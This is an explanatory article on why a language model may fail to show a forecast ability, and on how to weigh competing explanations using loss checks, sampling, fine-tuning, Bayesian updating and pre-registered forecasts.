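| Score the same model with a continuous metric | Clear gain over the previous model | Some gain, or none until the jump | Less gain than the compute should bring | Little gain |
| Take many more samples | Successes become measurable and more frequent than before | Rare successes, or none | Fewer successes than the compute should bring | No more successes than from a smaller model |
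| Fine-tune lightly, with a smaller model as control | Large gain, much larger than the control's | Gain if the model is close to the threshold | Gain no larger than that of a model with less compute | Little gain, or the same gain in both |
| Repeat or correct the run | Same score on the old test | Usually the same score | The ability appears | Same score |
| Train a still larger model | The new metric keeps improving | The ability appears | Depends on whether the fault recurs | The ability is still missing, or costs too much |

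The first four checks need very little compute compared with the last two. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2·10^26 FLOP. Producing a token takes about a third of the compute of training on one, so 10,000 attempts at each of 100 problems, with 1,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 2·10^21 FLOP. Repeating the training run would take about 60,000 times as much compute. Light fine-tuning can need even less compute than heavy sampling, but it requires collecting good demonstrations and having access to the model's parameters.

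#### Results that leave two readings standing

If the loss matches the forecast and a continuous metric shows a clear gain, the artefact and threshold readings are both still possible. The model has improved, but it is unclear whether it can already do the task. Fine-tuning helps to answer this but may not settle it, because a model just short of the threshold can also improve a lot from a few examples.

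If the loss is worse than a sound forecast predicted, the setback and limit readings are the main candidates. A corrected run would distinguish between them. Tests on small models, like those of Porian and colleagues, cost far less, so they should come first.

If the model's loss matches the forecast and nothing researchers try brings out the ability, the threshold and limit readings remain. Only a larger model can separate them. Its success would support the threshold reading, but its failure would clearly count against that reading only if supporters had predicted that the ability would appear by that size.

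Repeating a run with only the random seed changed can also leave both readings open. If the second run succeeds, the first may have been unlucky, which is a mild form of the setback reading, but the model must also have been close enough to a threshold for luck to matter. Zhao and colleagues found that by choosing among seeds they could make the same series of small models appear to show either a smooth improvement or a sudden breakthrough. A single repeat is therefore weak evidence, particularly if it gives the same result as the first run.

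#### When the cheap checks disagree

The result of the loss check depends on the validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another web collection. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups did equally well on a test of everyday descriptions at any given loss. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On a test of conversational questions, changing the validation text reversed which group looked better.

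A continuous metric can be misleading when models rarely succeed. van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, and ranked them by the probability each model gave to a worked solution. This ranking matched the models' true order slightly less well than a random ranking would on average. The same method did better on competition mathematics, but still not well.

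Sampling a model many times can also mislead. On the same exam questions, the share of problems a model solved at least once in 50 attempts gave almost no indication of its average success rate. Researchers who run all the checks and report the most favourable can therefore find support for almost any reading.

Hints may reduce the number of attempts needed to compare models. Showing each model part of the solution and letting it try each problem once ranked the seven models about as accurately as six unaided attempts per problem. On competition mathematics, it was about as accurate as five unaided attempts. If a new model needs clearly less of the solution than its predecessor to succeed, it has probably improved, even if both score near zero without help.

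### A worked example

Since most of these results only shift the balance between readings, it is useful to put numbers on the shift. Bayes' rule is to multiply the probability of each reading by the likelihood of the result if that reading is true, then rescale the products so that they add up to 100%. The following inputs are invented. The example starts with equal probabilities, then adds two results, a loss on forecast and a strong gain from light fine-tuning:

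| | Artefact | Threshold | Setback | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of a loss on forecast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability after that result | 33% | 33% | 7% | 26% |
| Likelihood of a strong gain from fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both results | 55% | 35% | 5% | 5% |

The loss result has a probability of only 0.2 under the setback reading, because most faults would have raised the loss. It has a probability of 0.7 under the limit reading, because some of that reading's supporters think the loss itself will stop falling. The result is equally likely under the artefact and threshold readings, so it does not help distinguish them.

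The fine-tuning evidence only weakly separates the artefact reading, which gives it a likelihood of 0.8, from the threshold reading, which gives it 0.5, and the 0.5 is debatable. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning lets models improve before they reach the ordinary threshold, so a supporter of the threshold reading could reasonably raise the 0.5 to 0.8. The two readings would then tie at 46% each. Someone who thinks that even light fine-tuning can easily teach a new ability might instead raise the likelihood under the limit reading from 0.1 to 0.4. The limit reading's final probability would then rise from 5% to 19%, and the artefact reading's would fall to 48%.

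If fine-tuning had not brought a strong gain, the likelihoods would be 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the final probabilities would be 13%, 32%, 10% and 45%. The threshold reading has a final probability of about a third with either result, because in this example its supporters had no firm expectation about fine-tuning. The result could raise or lower that probability more if they first said how close the model was to the threshold.

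The calculation also assumes that each result adds new information. A continuous metric and a large number of samples often measure much the same thing: the probability the model gives to correct answers. If each favours one reading by two to one, they shouldn't be counted together as four to one without checking how much they overlap.

### Several readings can be true of the same model

More than one of the four readings can be right about the same failure, although the example treats them as rivals. Suppose an ability appears only once the loss falls to 2.10, and a fault in the training run left the loss at 2.12 when it would otherwise have reached 2.09. Correcting the fault would have produced the ability, as supporters of the setback reading say. Training a larger model without correcting the fault could also have produced it, as supporters of the threshold reading say. If the larger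 model would have cost more than anyone was willing to pay, the cost claim is also right.

The artefact reading can be partly true. A better prompt might raise a score from 5% to 20% when the forecast was 60%, which would leave most of the shortfall unexplained. Estimating how much of the gap each remedy closes is then more informative than giving each reading a probability of being the only correct one.

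A conclusion about one ability need not apply to another, even in the same model. PaLM, for example, had to be larger for Word in Context but needed only a better prompt for Web of Lies. A conclusion about one model also does not carry over to its successor, which usually differs in data and training methods as well as size.

### What to record beforehand

Many of these disputes would be shorter if forecasters had written down what they expected. A useful record for a hypothetical model might read:

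- The model will score 40% on a named set of 500 problems, with an 80% chance of a score between 30% and 50%.
- The score is the share of exactly correct final answers. The probability of a worked solution is a second measure.
- Testers may use five examples in the prompt, 100 attempts per problem and fine-tuning on at most 200 demonstrations. They will report the result of each step separately and give a named smaller model the same treatment.
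- The forecast is for the prompt alone, with one attempt per problem. A score below 30% under those conditions counts as a failure, whatever the later steps bring out.

The error range matters most, because without it nobody can say whether a score of 33% is a failure. The range must cover both chance variation in the test and the uncertainty of the extrapolation. With 500 problems and a true success rate of 40%, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 4 points either way. Backtesting can help to estimate the uncertainty of the extrapolation. If a method has typically missed by 10 points over a hundredfold increase in compute, a range of 2 points for the next such increase is not credible. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors but no calibrated ranges, and suggest obtaining such ranges by refitting the curve to random resamples of the runs.

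Repeating small runs also makes the range more reliable. Van Adrichem and colleagues had a mean forecasting error of 3.3 points when they averaged several seeds at most sizes of the Delphi series, compared with 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size.

The record should include the formula and the method of fitting it. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, found that the equation, training set-up and optimisation method vary between studies and that any of them can change the conclusions. Someone who chooses among these options after seeing the result can often make a failed forecast look like a success. The paper provides a checklist for researchers.

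OpenAI did part of this for GPT-4. It registered its coding forecasts and, shortly after training began, forecast the loss without using partial results. It also said it would register forecasts for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field". The case of GPT-4.5 shows that outsiders have not been able to count on seeing such forecasts.

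### What only laboratories can supply

Outsiders can usually do little more than change the prompt, take more samples and, where a company offers it, fine-tune a model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods need either a family of models at several sizes or scores well above zero from many models. Someone who has only one new model with a new design doesn't have either.

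The laboratory that trained the model has the loss forecast, the final loss on the same text and the training logs. It also has the smaller models built by the same recipe, which are the best controls for fine-tuning, and the training data, which researchers need to rule out that the model was trained on the test. It can also say whether anyone changed the data, the settings or the test partway through.

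Companies have commercial reasons to keep much of this private. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the technical details of GPT-4, but said it planned to share more of them with third parties. A developer could give an outside auditor a dated forecast before training and the loss curve afterwards, and the auditor could publish only whether the run met the forecast and, if not, by how much it missed. That would be enough for the first check in the table.

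Open projects can go further by releasing files from training. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of the Delphi models, includes copies saved during training and repeated runs with different seeds in its list of downloadable files. These public files let van Adrichem and colleagues test their forecasting method on the series, and add the missing repeats, without training the largest model themselves.
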